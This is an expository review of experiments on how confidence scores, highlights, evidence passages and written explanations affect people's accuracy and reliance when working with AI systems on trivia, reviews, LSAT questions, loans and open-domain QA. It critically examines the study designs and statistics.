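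Calibration may still matter despite these results. The original network was only mildly miscalibrated, with an expected calibration error of 8.9 percentage points for rain and 6.4 for loans, which would be hard to notice in 20 cases. A correlation also does not capture all the harm from miscalibration. If a model overstated every probability by 10 points and people followed it, they would cancel too many picnics, but the correlation would stay the same. When Li and colleagues instead measured how often people took the AI's advice, a 10-point error made a clear difference.

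The benefit of the correction is also uncertain. It pushes probabilities towards 0% and 100%, and this wider spread could raise the correlation even if people did not understand the numbers any better. A higher correlation does not necessarily mean better decisions either, because people who have information missing from the model's forecast should sometimes depart from it.

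## Highlights and scores together in a trivia game

A user who sees both highlights and scores might use one to check the other, or might not have time to read both. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me*, tested such combinations in a trivia game where each player had a question-answering system as a teammate. They switched three displays on and off: a list of the system's guesses with scores, highlighted words in the question, and retrieved text as evidence. The eight combinations include the four needed to measure a joint effect of the guess list and the highlights. However, the list showed the system's answer along with its scores, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the scores.

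### The game

In Quizbowl, players see or hear a question one word at a time, with clues that go from obscure to easy. A player who thinks they know the answer "buzzes" to interrupt the question. In this version, they then had eight seconds to enter their answer. A right answer earns ten points, a wrong one loses five, and each player can answer a question only once.

A correct buzz earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5, so buzzing gains points on average when the probability of being right is above one third. Waiting brings easier clues, but an opponent may answer first. A good display would therefore help players recognise as early as possible when the system's guess is worth using.

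Feng and Boyd-Graber chose the game partly because people and computers are good at different kinds of questions. A computer can instantly match a quotation to a stored text, while people are better at following a chain of clues such as "predecessor of the Queen who pardoned Alan Turing".

### How the system produced its guesses and highlights

The system came from QANTA, a Quizbowl program built on the search engine Elasticsearch. It searches with the words revealed so far, finds the most relevant Wikipedia page or old Quizbowl question, and returns the answer attached to it. During the experiment, it updated its guesses every four words.

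Search engines of this kind score a document by the words it shares with the query. *MultiReQA* (2020), a comparison of retrieval methods for question answering, gives the formula for BM25, a common scoring method:

score = Σᵢ IDF(qᵢ) × f(qᵢ) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(qᵢ) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A)]

The sum runs over the words qᵢ in the query. IDF(qᵢ) is a weight that is larger for rarer words, and f(qᵢ) is the number of times the word occurs in the document. L is the document's length, A is the average document length, and k₁ and b are adjustable constants. With k₁ = 1.2 and a document of average length, a word that occurs once adds its IDF to the score, and a word that occurs five times adds about 1.8 times its IDF.

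Players could see up to three displays based on this search:

- **Guesses:** the ten highest-scoring answers with their scores. For a question about the Congo River, the list began with Congo River (0.1987), Zambezi (0.1121) and Yukon River (0.0956).
- **Highlights:** the words in the question that matched the most important words in the text retrieved for the top guess.
- **Evidence:** short extracts from the documents that best supported the top guess.

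The highlights are probably more faithful than most saliency maps for neural networks, because the system chooses its answer by matching words. But they explain only the top guess. A word that matches the text about both the Congo and the Zambezi is highlighted the same way as a word that matches only the text about the Congo, so the highlights don't show why the system ranked the Congo above the Zambezi.

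The scores are the search engine's raw output, which Feng and Boyd-Graber deliberately left unchanged. They are not probabilities, so a score of 0.1987 does not mean that the Congo has a 20 per cent chance of being right. Feng and Boyd-Graber still consider the scores a strong signal of uncertainty. A player might reasonably trust the top guess more when it has a large lead over the second, but would need experience with the system to know how large a lead is enough.

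### Who played and what they saw

The researchers commissioned 160 new questions so that nobody could have seen them before. They recruited 40 Quizbowl enthusiasts through an online forum and 40 novices through the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk. After removing people who had answered very few questions, they had 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices.

For each question, the software randomly chose one of the eight combinations of displays, favouring those that the player had seen less often. Each player could therefore be compared with themselves across displays, which matters in a game where skill varies so much. Random assignment also gives this study an advantage over *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an observational study of a later trivia tournament.

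Experts competed against other people, who might have different displays, and could win a prize for finishing all 160 questions. Novices played alone and had to answer at least 20 questions and finish with a positive score. Most novices stopped at 20, so they saw each combination only two or three times. Seven experts answered every question, supplying 1,120 of the 1,983 expert answers, or 56 per cent.

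Any difference between the groups could therefore come from competition, practice or motivation as well as from knowledge. The researchers also acknowledge that changing the displays after every question may have distracted players and that they should have included warm-up questions.

### Combo gain and combo loss

Feng and Boyd-Graber used a regression to separate the effect of the displays from differences between players and questions. They fitted it separately for experts and novices:

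chance of a right answer = baseline + displays + player + question + buzzing position

The displays term has one coefficient for each of the eight combinations. A positive coefficient means that players were more likely to be right with that combination. For experts, the model also included the number of active players and the accuracy of the best one.

The researchers measured a joint effect by subtracting the coefficients for a combination's parts from the coefficient for the combination. They called a positive result a "combo gain" and a negative one a "combo loss". This is the four-condition contrast with the no-display condition set to zero. The size of the effect depends on that choice of zero, because raising all eight coefficients by .1 and lowering the baseline to match would leave the predictions unchanged but reduce every two-display combo effect by .1.

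The coefficients also exclude any effect the displays had on accuracy by changing when players buzzed. The regression holds buzzing position constant, so it compares players who answered at the same point in the question. If highlights made someone answer earlier, with fewer clues, the regression would attribute any resulting errors to early buzzing rather than to the highlights. The researchers analysed buzzing positions separately for this reason, but neither analysis gives a display's total effect on the share of right answers.

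The estimates are probably imprecise, especially for novices. Each of the eight combinations had about 75 novice answers and 248 expert answers. If about half the answers were right, a simple four-way comparison would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 23 percentage points for novices and 12 for experts. Adjusting for players and questions can reduce this error, but the novice regression estimated about 200 coefficients from 600 answers.

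### Which displays helped experts and novices

Feng and Boyd-Graber found that highlights and evidence improved accuracy for both experts and novices. The most useful single display was highlights for experts and evidence for novices. Experts were less affected by the displays overall, possibly because they were more confident in their own answers.

Experts also got an extra benefit from seeing highlights and evidence together, but novices did not. The researchers suggest that experts knew when they could safely look away from the question and could quickly judge whether the evidence was relevant. Novices may have had too much to read.

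However, when the game showed highlights and evidence together, it also marked the words in the evidence that matched the question, so players could quickly see where the two texts agreed. Neither display did this alone. The experts' gain may come from these extra marks rather than from combining question highlights with plain evidence.

For novices, showing guesses and evidence together produced a combo loss. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest information overload as a general reason for such losses, and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Research Statement*, summarises the experiment as showing that explanations help everyone but easily overwhelm novices. Duplication could also produce the loss, because evidence often contains the answer or a strong hint of it, so a player who has read it has less to gain from the list of guesses.

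If novices were overwhelmed, they should have done worse with both displays than with evidence alone. If the displays merely duplicated each other, novices should have done at least as well with both as with evidence alone, but gained less than the sum of the separate gains. A combined gain smaller than that sum is compatible with either explanation, so by itself it does not show that designers should hide one of the displays.

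### Earlier answers and trust in the system

Players in both groups answered earliest with highlights. Highlights require little effort because they appear in the text that players are already reading. Novices in particular gave correct answers much earlier in the question when they had highlights.

Without any display, novices buzzed much later than experts. With displays, novices buzzed at about the same point as experts but were still less accurate. Experts also got more questions right early on but did not become significantly more aggressive. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the system too much, while experts could ignore its bad suggestions.

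Over-reliance is a plausible explanation, but the timing of answers is only indirect evidence for it, because a player who learns the right answer from the system should also buzz earlier. To measure over-reliance, the researchers would need to report how often novices adopted the system's wrong guesses with each display and how often they gave the same wrong answers without help. The experiment also did not measure trust as an attitude.

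The novices' incentives make their behaviour harder to interpret. They had no opponent to beat, so they would not have lost any points by waiting for easier clues. A novice who buzzed early may have trusted the system too much, or may have accepted a higher risk of error to finish a paid task quickly. The displays would make hurrying easier by giving the novice an answer to enter.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found a similar difference between experts and novices. Novices consistently followed the AI, while experienced tutors sometimes rejected its correct suggestions. Whether novices are too trusting depends on how accurate the AI is compared with their own judgement.

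### Thoreau and Copernicus

Two questions from the expert games show how highlights and evidence could help or fail. The answer to one was Henry David Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*. An early clue was that its author had refused to pay a poll tax that supported the Mexican-American War. The evidence mentioned Thoreau's refusal, the tax, the war and his night in jail. The software highlighted "refused", "poll tax" and "Mexican-American War" in both the clue and the evidence.

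Twelve experts answered this question, eight of them correctly. The three who had the evidence all answered correctly before the halfway point. Among the others, the earliest correct answer came 72 per cent of the way through.

The evidence gave players Thoreau's name, which was missing from the question. Someone who knew that Thoreau wrote *Civil Disobedience* could work out the answer without trusting the system's guess. The highlights made it easier to see that the passage described the same events, but without the evidence they would only have marked clues already on the screen.

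In the other question, the clue described a man whose book first appeared with a preface by Andreas Osiander called *Ad Lectorem*. The system correctly guessed Copernicus. Its evidence included the statement that the *Ad Lectorem* preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him", with "book", "preface" and "Ad Lectorem" highlighted. Three experts saw this and gave other answers before the halfway point.

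The evidence strongly supports Copernicus, since the question says that someone else wrote the preface. Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that the word "not" confused players who were reading quickly. The highlights could not resolve the confusion because they marked the words the texts shared without showing how those words were related. Matching words made a wrong answer look well supported in the Genghis Khan example, but here they failed to convince players that the right answer was correct.

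These cases are useful illustrations, but only three players in each saw the relevant display. The experts who missed Copernicus may have had another answer in mind and paid little attention to the evidence. Because the software assigned displays at random, the experiment can show whether showing a display made a difference, but not whether players looked at it. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest using an eye tracker to find out.

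### Guesses with highlights

The combination of guesses and highlights comes closest to showing a model's confidence beside a saliency explanation. With evidence switched off, players saw one of the following:

| | Guesses off | Guesses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Highlights off** | Question only | Question, ten possible answers and their scores |
| **Highlights on** | Question with marked words | Question with marked words, ten possible answers and their scores |

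These four conditions can show whether highlights helped more or less when the list of guesses was present. However, in their discussion of the regression, Feng and Boyd-Graber discuss the other two pairs and do not describe a gain or loss for this one. They found that highlights are more useful than guess lists, but this compares the two displays separately and does not establish how well they work together.

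Even a clear gain from the combination would be hard to attribute to the scores, because switching on the guesses showed players the system's answer and up to nine alternatives, each with a score. A player might benefit from recognising the right answer in third place, whatever its score. Isolating the effect of the scores would require another condition that listed the same guesses without scores.

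When highlights appeared without guesses or evidence, players saw marks that explained an answer they couldn't see. The marks could help by drawing attention to an important clue, such as "poll tax", but couldn't help players decide whether to accept a particular answer. In the study by Pafla and colleagues, by contrast, everyone saw the answer and had to judge it.

### A later version with a neural network

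*Learning to Explain Selectively* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2022) modified the trivia game in ways that address some of these problems. The system's top guess was now always visible. A separate display added its top five guesses with confidence scores. Players could also see question highlights without evidence highlights. The guesser was a BERT model, and the highlights came from a gradient-based attribution method.

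The new experiment tested whether software could learn which displays to show each player. For every question, an algorithm chose a combination of displays based on the player's past performance, the system's confidence and features of the explanations. The algorithm was designed to maximise a score that rewarded early correct answers, with 0.3 points for a correct answer halfway through the question and 0.05 for one at the end.

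Twenty experts played a 144-question tournament, and 20 crowd workers each answered 60 questions alone. Both groups scored higher when the algorithm chose the displays than when they saw all of them, though the difference was small for crowd workers. For experts, the algorithm at first favoured the list of alternatives and scores. After about 60 questions, it ranked question highlights first, evidence second and the alternatives third, the same order as in the earlier study.

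This makes it less likely that highlights had worked only because players could not see the answer. But the algorithm's choices are indirect evidence, since they depend on how it learned as well as on how much each display helped. The experiment also did not estimate how much highlights helped beyond confidence scores alone, because it compared ways of choosing displays.

The results also complicate the idea that novices trust the system too much. One group of players saw the system's guess and a colour indicating whether it would buzz. If they had followed the system, they would have done as well as it did playing alone. Both experts and crowd workers did worse, so at least some of them would have scored higher by relying on the system more.

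## Highlights added to a visible confidence score in review and law-school tasks

If users can already see a confidence score, highlighting the words behind an answer may not help them more. The trivia game could not test this because its scores came with a list of possible answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by showing every assisted participant an AI's answer and confidence, and showing some of the participants explanations too. The explanations made almost no difference to accuracy. However, the explanations were word highlights for classifying reviews and written arguments for exam questions, so the study did not test word highlights on question answering.

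### Confidence and explanations tested separately

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had earlier compared a confidence score with an explanation in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, but never showed the two together. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts in American census data, such as age, occupation and marital status. They made their own prediction, saw information from the AI, and chose which prediction to submit. After each of the 40 cases, they learned whether they and the AI had been right.

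The confidence experiment had 72 participants. Half saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers checked that these figures were well calibrated and chose cases with confidence spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent.

People who saw the scores chose the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent. At lower levels, the scores made little difference. People without scores chose its prediction about equally often at every confidence level. The scores worked just as well for participants who had to decide whether to use the AI's prediction without seeing it.

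This better-adjusted trust did not make people's final predictions more accurate. Participants alone were right 65 per cent of the time and the AI 75 per cent, and the AI did better at every level of confidence. When its confidence was high, people seldom disagreed with it anyway. A low score gave them reason to doubt the AI's answer, but their own predictions in those cases were no better than the AI's.

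For the explanation experiment, the researchers recruited nine more people and showed them a bar chart of Shapley values, with one bar for each fact. These people chose the AI's prediction about equally often regardless of its confidence, as did those who saw neither display. But with only nine people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects. The explanation group also took part separately, so people were not randomly assigned to the displays.

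The bars in the chart pointed towards a higher or lower income, and if they nearly cancelled out, the model was unsure. To judge the model's confidence from the chart, participants would have had to add up the bar lengths by eye. The researchers suspect that people looked only at whether the longest bars made sense. Marital status often had a long bar, and it seems a sensible reason for a prediction whether the model is confident or not.

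### Making the AI about as accurate as its users

Bansal and colleagues began with a weakness in several earlier studies, which had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its answers. In those studies, the AI alone was more accurate than people with its help. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, for example, they were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. In such a task, people can improve their accuracy simply by accepting more of the AI's answers.

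The researchers therefore chose items on which the AI, a version of the language model RoBERTa, was about as accurate as people.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law-school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Positive or negative? | Positive or negative? | Choose one of four answers |
| Items per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| AI's accuracy | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People's accuracy in a pilot | 87% | 85% | 67% |
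| Explanation | Highlighted words or phrases | Highlighted words or phrases | Written arguments |

The law-school questions came from a preparation book for the LSAT, an American admission test that includes logical reasoning. In total, 1,626 people took part, with about 100 in each condition. One group for each task worked without the AI. Everyone else saw its answer and confidence, either alone or with one of these additions:

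- an explanation of the AI's answer
- explanations of its top two answers
- an adaptive explanation, which covered one or two answers depending on the AI's confidence.

LIME chose the highlighted words for reviews. Another group saw adaptive explanations, in which one of the researchers had picked a convincing phrase for each side. The researchers calibrated the confidence scores for reviews with isotonic regression.

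The researchers found no automatic method that could explain the LSAT answers well, so one of them wrote the explanations, condensing the book's explanation to at most two sentences for right answers and writing an equally concise argument for wrong ones. These texts were not attributions, since they were not based on what had influenced the model. The LSAT display also rescaled the confidence in the top two answers to add up to 100 per cent. If the model gave its top answer a probability of 40 per cent and its second answer 20 per cent, participants would see 67 per cent for the top answer.

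Participants learned the right answer after each item. For reviews, they earned five cents per correct judgement and a bonus for accuracy above 90 per cent. The AI was right 84 per cent of the time, so always copying it would not earn the bonus.

### How much the explanations added

For beer reviews, people working alone had an average accuracy of .82 and the AI scored .84. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored .89, better than either alone. People who also saw highlights for the AI's answer scored .88, which was not significantly different (p = .24).

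On the LSAT task, seeing the AI's answer and confidence also raised accuracy, by 20.1 per cent relative to people working alone, and written explanations brought no significant further gain. For book reviews, the relative gain from the answer and confidence was only 2.2 per cent, and highlights again did not significantly increase it.

The review results come from enough participants to rule out all but small benefits. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed the data and estimated how much each explanation changed accuracy compared with confidence alone. The table gives these changes in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals.

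| Added explanation | Beer reviews | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights for the AI's answer | −1 (−2 to 0) | +1 (0 to 2) |
| Highlights for both answers | −2 (−3 to −1) | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| Adaptive highlights | −1 (−2 to 0) | +1 (0 to 2) |
| Adaptive highlights chosen by a researcher | 0 (−1 to 1) | 0 (−1 to 1) |

The interval for ordinary highlights on beer reviews is slightly wider, from about −2.5 to +0.5 points, when calculated from the spread of scores that Bansal and colleagues report. This estimate is still far more precise than those from the small groups in the study by Pafla and colleagues. Highlights evidently add very little to a confidence score for short reviews that people can easily judge for themselves.

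Guo, Ustun and Hullman also asked whether the explanations could have helped. An explanation is calculated from the text and the model's prediction, so a perfect reasoner who had both would gain nothing from it. People are not perfect reasoners, and an explanation might help them notice something they had missed. To measure this potential, the researchers calculated how well an ideal decision-maker could do with a given set of information V:

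R(V) = average over v of maxₐ E[u(a, s) | V = v]

Here v is the information available in a particular case, a is the decision and s is the truth. E stands for the expected value, and u is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. R(V) is therefore the best accuracy that anyone could achieve by using V alone. If A is the decision that people make without an explanation and Z is the explanation, the information that Z adds is

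R(A, Z) − R(A)

This difference was close to zero for nearly all the review explanations, which means the highlighted words added almost no information about the right answer once the ideal decision-maker knew what people had decided. The calculation leaves out any benefit from drawing a reader's attention to part of the review, but the experiment found little sign of that benefit either. A supporting passage can help more than highlights because it may contain facts the user lacks, and in the experiment by González and colleagues such passages improved on a confidence score.

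Results were very different for the fake hotel reviews, where LIME highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and random highlights raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no information about a review, so most of the benefit probably did not come from people learning which words mattered. According to Zhang and colleagues, the displays in that task made people more willing to accept the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong.

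### Right answers, wrong answers and book reviews

The small overall differences hide opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but made them less accurate on beer reviews and LSAT questions when it was wrong. Pafla and colleagues described this dilemma.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights for its answer did about 5 per cent better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's errors on book reviews were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to rely on it less after seeing a few. In a sample of written comments, 30 per cent of participants who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23 per cent for beer reviews and 11 per cent for LSAT questions.

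That may explain why highlights did no harm, but not why they helped, because people who saw only the confidence score had the same chance to learn from the obvious mistakes. The difference could also be due to the particular reviews. Everyone saw the same 50, and the AI was wrong about only eight of them. On the LSAT, it was wrong about seven of 20 questions. Such small sets of errors are weak evidence about how people respond to AI errors in general, however many people take part.

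The comments also suggest that people seldom used explanations to check the AI's reasoning, as researchers had hoped they would. Of those who saw explanations, 42 per cent said they had used them, but only 5 per cent mentioned checking the reasoning. Another 9 per cent used them to read faster. Across all the assisted groups, 22 per cent mentioned using the confidence score, with about the same share among those who saw explanations and those who didn't. Some accepted any answer above a personal cutoff, such as 85 per cent confidence.

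People liked explanations written or chosen by a researcher more than they benefited from them. On beer reviews, 53 per cent found the adaptive highlights useful when a researcher had chosen the phrases, compared with 38 per cent when LIME had chosen the words, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

### Why the joint effect remains unknown

No group saw explanations without confidence scores, so the experiment can measure what an explanation adds to a score, but not the joint effect of the two. Perhaps highlights would have helped without a score, but the score already provided the same benefit. Or perhaps they would have had no effect with or without one.

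The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's answer without a confidence score or highlights. People working alone did not see the answer, so the rise from .82 to .89 on beer reviews combines the effect of a second opinion with the effect of the score, and the experiment gives no direct evidence that the score itself helped. Bansal and colleagues left out the answer-only condition deliberately because they considered an answer with a confidence score a stronger baseline for testing explanations. That choice is reasonable for a designer who has already decided to show confidence.

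### Adaptive explanation

In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues had noticed that explaining both possible answers made people less likely to follow the AI's errors, while explaining only the AI's answer worked better when it was right. They tried to combine the advantages by letting the AI's confidence decide which explanation to show:

1. The model chooses an answer and calculates its confidence.
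2. The software compares this confidence with a threshold. For reviews, the threshold was the median confidence across the 50 items, about 89 per cent.
3. If the confidence is above the threshold, the display explains only the model's answer.
4. If it is below, the display also gives the case for the model's second choice.

For example, the AI wrongly classified one book review as positive with 62.7 per cent confidence. Because this was below the threshold, the display marked the most positive sentence in one colour and the most negative in another. This gave a reader who might have stopped after one of these sentences a reason to read the other. On the LSAT, participants saw a written argument for each of the AI's top two answers.

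When the AI's confidence was low, people who saw adaptive explanations agreed with it less often than people who saw only the case for its answer, as the researchers had intended. But accuracy with adaptive explanations did not differ significantly from accuracy with the confidence score alone on beer reviews (p = .31), book reviews (p = .28) or LSAT questions (p = .87).

The numbers of right and wrong answers on each side of the threshold help explain this. They were the same for both kinds of review.

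| AI's confidence | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 24 | 1 |
| Below the threshold | 18 | 7 |

Even below the threshold, the AI was right 72 per cent of the time. Suppose the second set of highlights makes people reject another 10 per cent of these answers, whether right or wrong. On average, each person would avoid 0.7 errors but make 1.8 new ones. To improve accuracy, people have to reject mainly the wrong answers, and a general warning to be careful does not help them identify those. The LSAT is harder still, since someone who correctly rejects the AI's answer must then choose among the other three.

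Adaptive explanation also gives users little new information. A second colour means the AI's confidence is below 89 per cent, but the screen already shows the exact figure. The counterargument might be more useful in a system that does not show its confidence, but Bansal and colleagues did not test one.

They also wonder whether participants found it hard to form their own opinion because the AI's answer appeared with each review from the start. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a procedure that avoids this problem. One person and the AI judge each case independently, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

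The researchers simulated this procedure with data from ten earlier datasets, including the beer and book reviews. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, and it did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. This was partly because people seldom changed their minds. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time, while an independent second person agreed with it 71 per cent of the time. The procedure needs extra labour, though, because it called for a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

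### Explanations for people who distrust the system

A system could decide when to explain an answer based on a person's trust instead of the AI's confidence. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this with two tasks in *Adjust for Trust*. People with university degrees answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for a patient. Each condition had 30 people for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses, and each person worked through 30 problems.

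Participants first gave their own answer, then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence and could change their own. After learning which answer was right, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers measured under-reliance and over-reliance only when a participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they accepted its diagnoses. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent at other times. They also accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower.

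To counter under-reliance, the researchers had GPT-4o write three or four sentences supporting each possible answer. One group never saw these explanations, another always saw them, and a third saw them only when their latest trust rating was below 5. When trust was this low, under-reliance was 13 to 31 per cent lower in the third group than in the group that never saw explanations, depending on the task, and final answers were 10 to 19 per cent more accurate.

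Always showing explanations did not work as well. It made doctors less accurate, and on science questions with a calibrated AI, it increased under-reliance when trust was low. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw an explanation every time had seen many misleading ones and stopped believing them.

The largest gains came with an overconfident AI, tested on science questions. When it stated 80 per cent confidence, it was right about 70 per cent of the time. Participants' trust was low more often with this AI than with a calibrated one, so there were more chances to intervene. If confident errors have made people reluctant to act on the scores, as in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, explanations may help by giving them something else to judge. But explanations do not correct the score, and a persuasive one could also restore more trust than the AI's accuracy justifies.

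When trust was above 8, GPT-4o instead gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. These counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 per cent. Like supporting explanations, they worked less well when shown all the time.

In a further test with a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, 30 people saw explanations chosen according to their trust and 30 saw none. Under-reliance at low trust was 44 per cent with explanations and 65 per cent without. Over-reliance at high trust was 42 per cent with explanations and 56 per cent without. The benefit therefore did not depend on using a simulated AI.

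Some of the benefit may have come from waiting, because people who saw a supporting explanation could not submit their final answer for 15 seconds. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause without an explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a 10-second message saying the AI was thinking did not help, but this delay came before the AI's answer appeared. No low-trust group saw an answer with no explanation and then had to wait, so it is unclear how much the explanation itself contributed.

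Comparing only low-trust moments is also a problem because an explanation that works may raise a person's trust, leaving fewer such moments to count. Those that remain may come from more stubborn people or harder questions, so the groups are no longer strictly comparable, even though the researchers assigned people at random. Under-reliance also fell when the researchers counted disagreements at every level of trust, but they did not test whether the drop was statistically significant.

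A working product would also need to estimate how much its user trusts it. The researchers tried to infer trust from earlier answers and outcomes, but their best estimate correlated only moderately with people's ratings (.51). As in the review study, everyone saw the AI's confidence, so these results do not show the joint effect of highlights and confidence either.

### Loan decisions at high and low confidence

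An explanation could also be more useful at some levels of confidence than at others. Cau and Spano (2025) examined this in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, a study at the University of Cagliari in which 288 people approved or rejected loans. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy, and four more groups saw these with different kinds of explanation. One explanation was a bar chart of Shapley values, much like the one Zhang and colleagues used.

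People followed the AI much more often when its confidence was high. The Shapley charts did not significantly improve accuracy at the study's strict threshold of .01 (p = .035). No explanation's effect differed significantly between high and low confidence, but the study had about 48 people per group and eight loans per person, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

The choice of loans also made the confidence score misleading. The AI was right about two of the four loans it predicted with high confidence and three of the four it predicted with low confidence. Participants first judged eight practice loans with the same mix and learned the right decision after each one, so they had some chance to notice this, but eight cases are few to learn from. The result shows how strongly a score can influence people, but not whether an explanation would improve decisions when the score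 is informative.

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) later analysed data from 242 people in this study and one on hiring. When the AI was right, the odds of deciding correctly were 1.46 times as high for people given explanations of individual decisions as for people given more general rules or summaries. High confidence multiplied the odds by 2.83, and the advantage of individual explanations was about the same at both levels of confidence. But when an AI is right, deciding correctly just means agreeing with it, so this advantage could reflect greater acceptance rather than better judgement.

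When the AI was wrong and unsure, individual explanations seemed to reduce over-reliance among people who do not particularly enjoy effortful thinking and increase it among those who do. This result comes from only 133 decisions and was barely significant (p = .041). The reported percentages also don't match the regression. Among people who enjoy such thinking less, over-reliance reportedly fell from 28 to 11 per cent, but the regression coefficients imply a fall from about 81 to 62 per cent in the hiring task. Until someone replicates the finding, it is too uncertain to justify showing different explanations to different kinds of people.

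## Supporting passages compared with calibrated confidence

*Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021; final version of a 2020 preprint) tested whether people judge answers better with a calibrated confidence score and supporting evidence than with the score alone.

### The system and its seven displays

The questions were real Google searches from a dataset called Natural Questions, and the system looked for answers in Wikipedia, which it had split into passages of 100 tokens. One network turned the question q into a vector E_Q(q), and another turned each passage p into a vector E_P(p). The system retrieved the passages with the highest

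similarity(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

A reader model then scored each retrieved passage and each possible answer within it, and the system returned the answer with the highest product of the two scores.

Participants either heard a voice assistant or read its response on a screen. For a question about how many seasons the television series *Marco Polo* had, the system answered "two" with 41 per cent confidence. The displays would have been as follows:

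| Display | Content | Spoken | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | "Two" | Yes | No |
| Confidence | The answer and the score of 41 per cent | Yes | No |
| Sentence | Answer, score, article title and the sentence containing the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Passage | The same, but with the whole passage | Yes | Yes |
| Summary | Answer, score, article title and one sentence that a researcher wrote to condense the passage | Yes | No |

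Each of the seven groups had 75 crowd workers, who each accepted or rejected the answers to 40 questions. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers used three sets of questions, so 25 people in each group judged each answer. The researchers left out each worker's first four judgements as practice.

They also removed some questions, including those where the system had found the right answer in an irrelevant passage. For example, when asked who plays Oscar in *The Office*, it correctly named Oscar Nuñez but cited a sentence that described him only as an actor and comedian. Removing these questions favours the evidence displays, because every right answer in the experiment came with text that supported it. In ordinary use, people would sometimes see a right answer beside a useless passage and might reject the answer.

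### What accepting an answer was worth

Each accepted answer won or lost 15 cents, and rejected answers did not count. If q is the probability that an answer is right, the expected gain from accepting it is

15q − 15(1 − q) = 30q − 15 cents

Accepting an answer loses 3.9 cents on average at 37 per cent confidence and gains 3 cents at 60 per cent. These figures assume that the confidence scores were still well calibrated for the selected questions, which is uncertain because the researchers chose the questions so that half the answers would be wrong.

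The same payoffs show what better judgement was worth over the whole task. The highest possible bonus on the 36 scored questions was $2.70, which means that 18 of the answers were right and 18 were wrong. If a person accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones, the bonus is

18 × 15a − 18 × 15b = 270 × (a − b) cents

People who heard only the answer and its confidence score accepted about 76 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, which is worth about 98 cents. People who read the passage accepted 85 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, which is worth about $1.49, compared with nothing for accepting every answer.

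### Accuracy with and without evidence

The paper gives a number for the share of wrong answers accepted in four groups. Since half the answers were right, the share of right answers accepted in each of these groups can be calculated from that number and the group's accuracy. For the other groups, accuracy gives only the difference between the two shares.

| Display | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
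|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken answer only | 57.2% | – | – | 14 |
| Spoken confidence | 68.1% | 76% | 40% | 36 |
| Spoken passage | 70.4% | – | – | 41 |
| Spoken summary | 71.3% | – | – | 43 |
| Spoken sentence | 75.6% | 85% | 34% | 51 |
| Visual sentence | 74.7% | 81% | 32% | 49 |
| Visual passage | 77.6% | 85% | 30% | 55 |

The confidence score alone raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points (p < .01), direct evidence that the experiment by Bansal and colleagues could not provide.

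Adding a spoken sentence raised accuracy by another 7.5 points (p < .01). People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so they were better at detecting errors. With the spoken passage or summary, people also accepted more right answers, but they did not accept significantly fewer wrong ones. Neither made people significantly more accurate than the score alone.

The visual results are harder to compare with confidence scores alone because nobody read a score without evidence. The visual passage's 9.5-point advantage over spoken confidence therefore includes any effect of reading instead of listening. However, people did about equally well whether they read or heard the sentence, so most of the advantage probably comes from the evidence.

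### Listening and reading

Long passages worked better on a screen than in speech (77.6 against 70.4 per cent, p < .01). Listeners needed a median of 45 seconds per question, while readers needed 16 and could reread difficult parts. Over 85 per cent of readers thought the passage was the right length, compared with 30 per cent of listeners.

González and colleagues conclude that passages are the best explanations on a screen and single sentences are the best in speech. The evidence is stronger for speech, where listeners did significantly better with the sentence than with the passage. Readers did 2.9 points better with the passage, but that difference was not significant.

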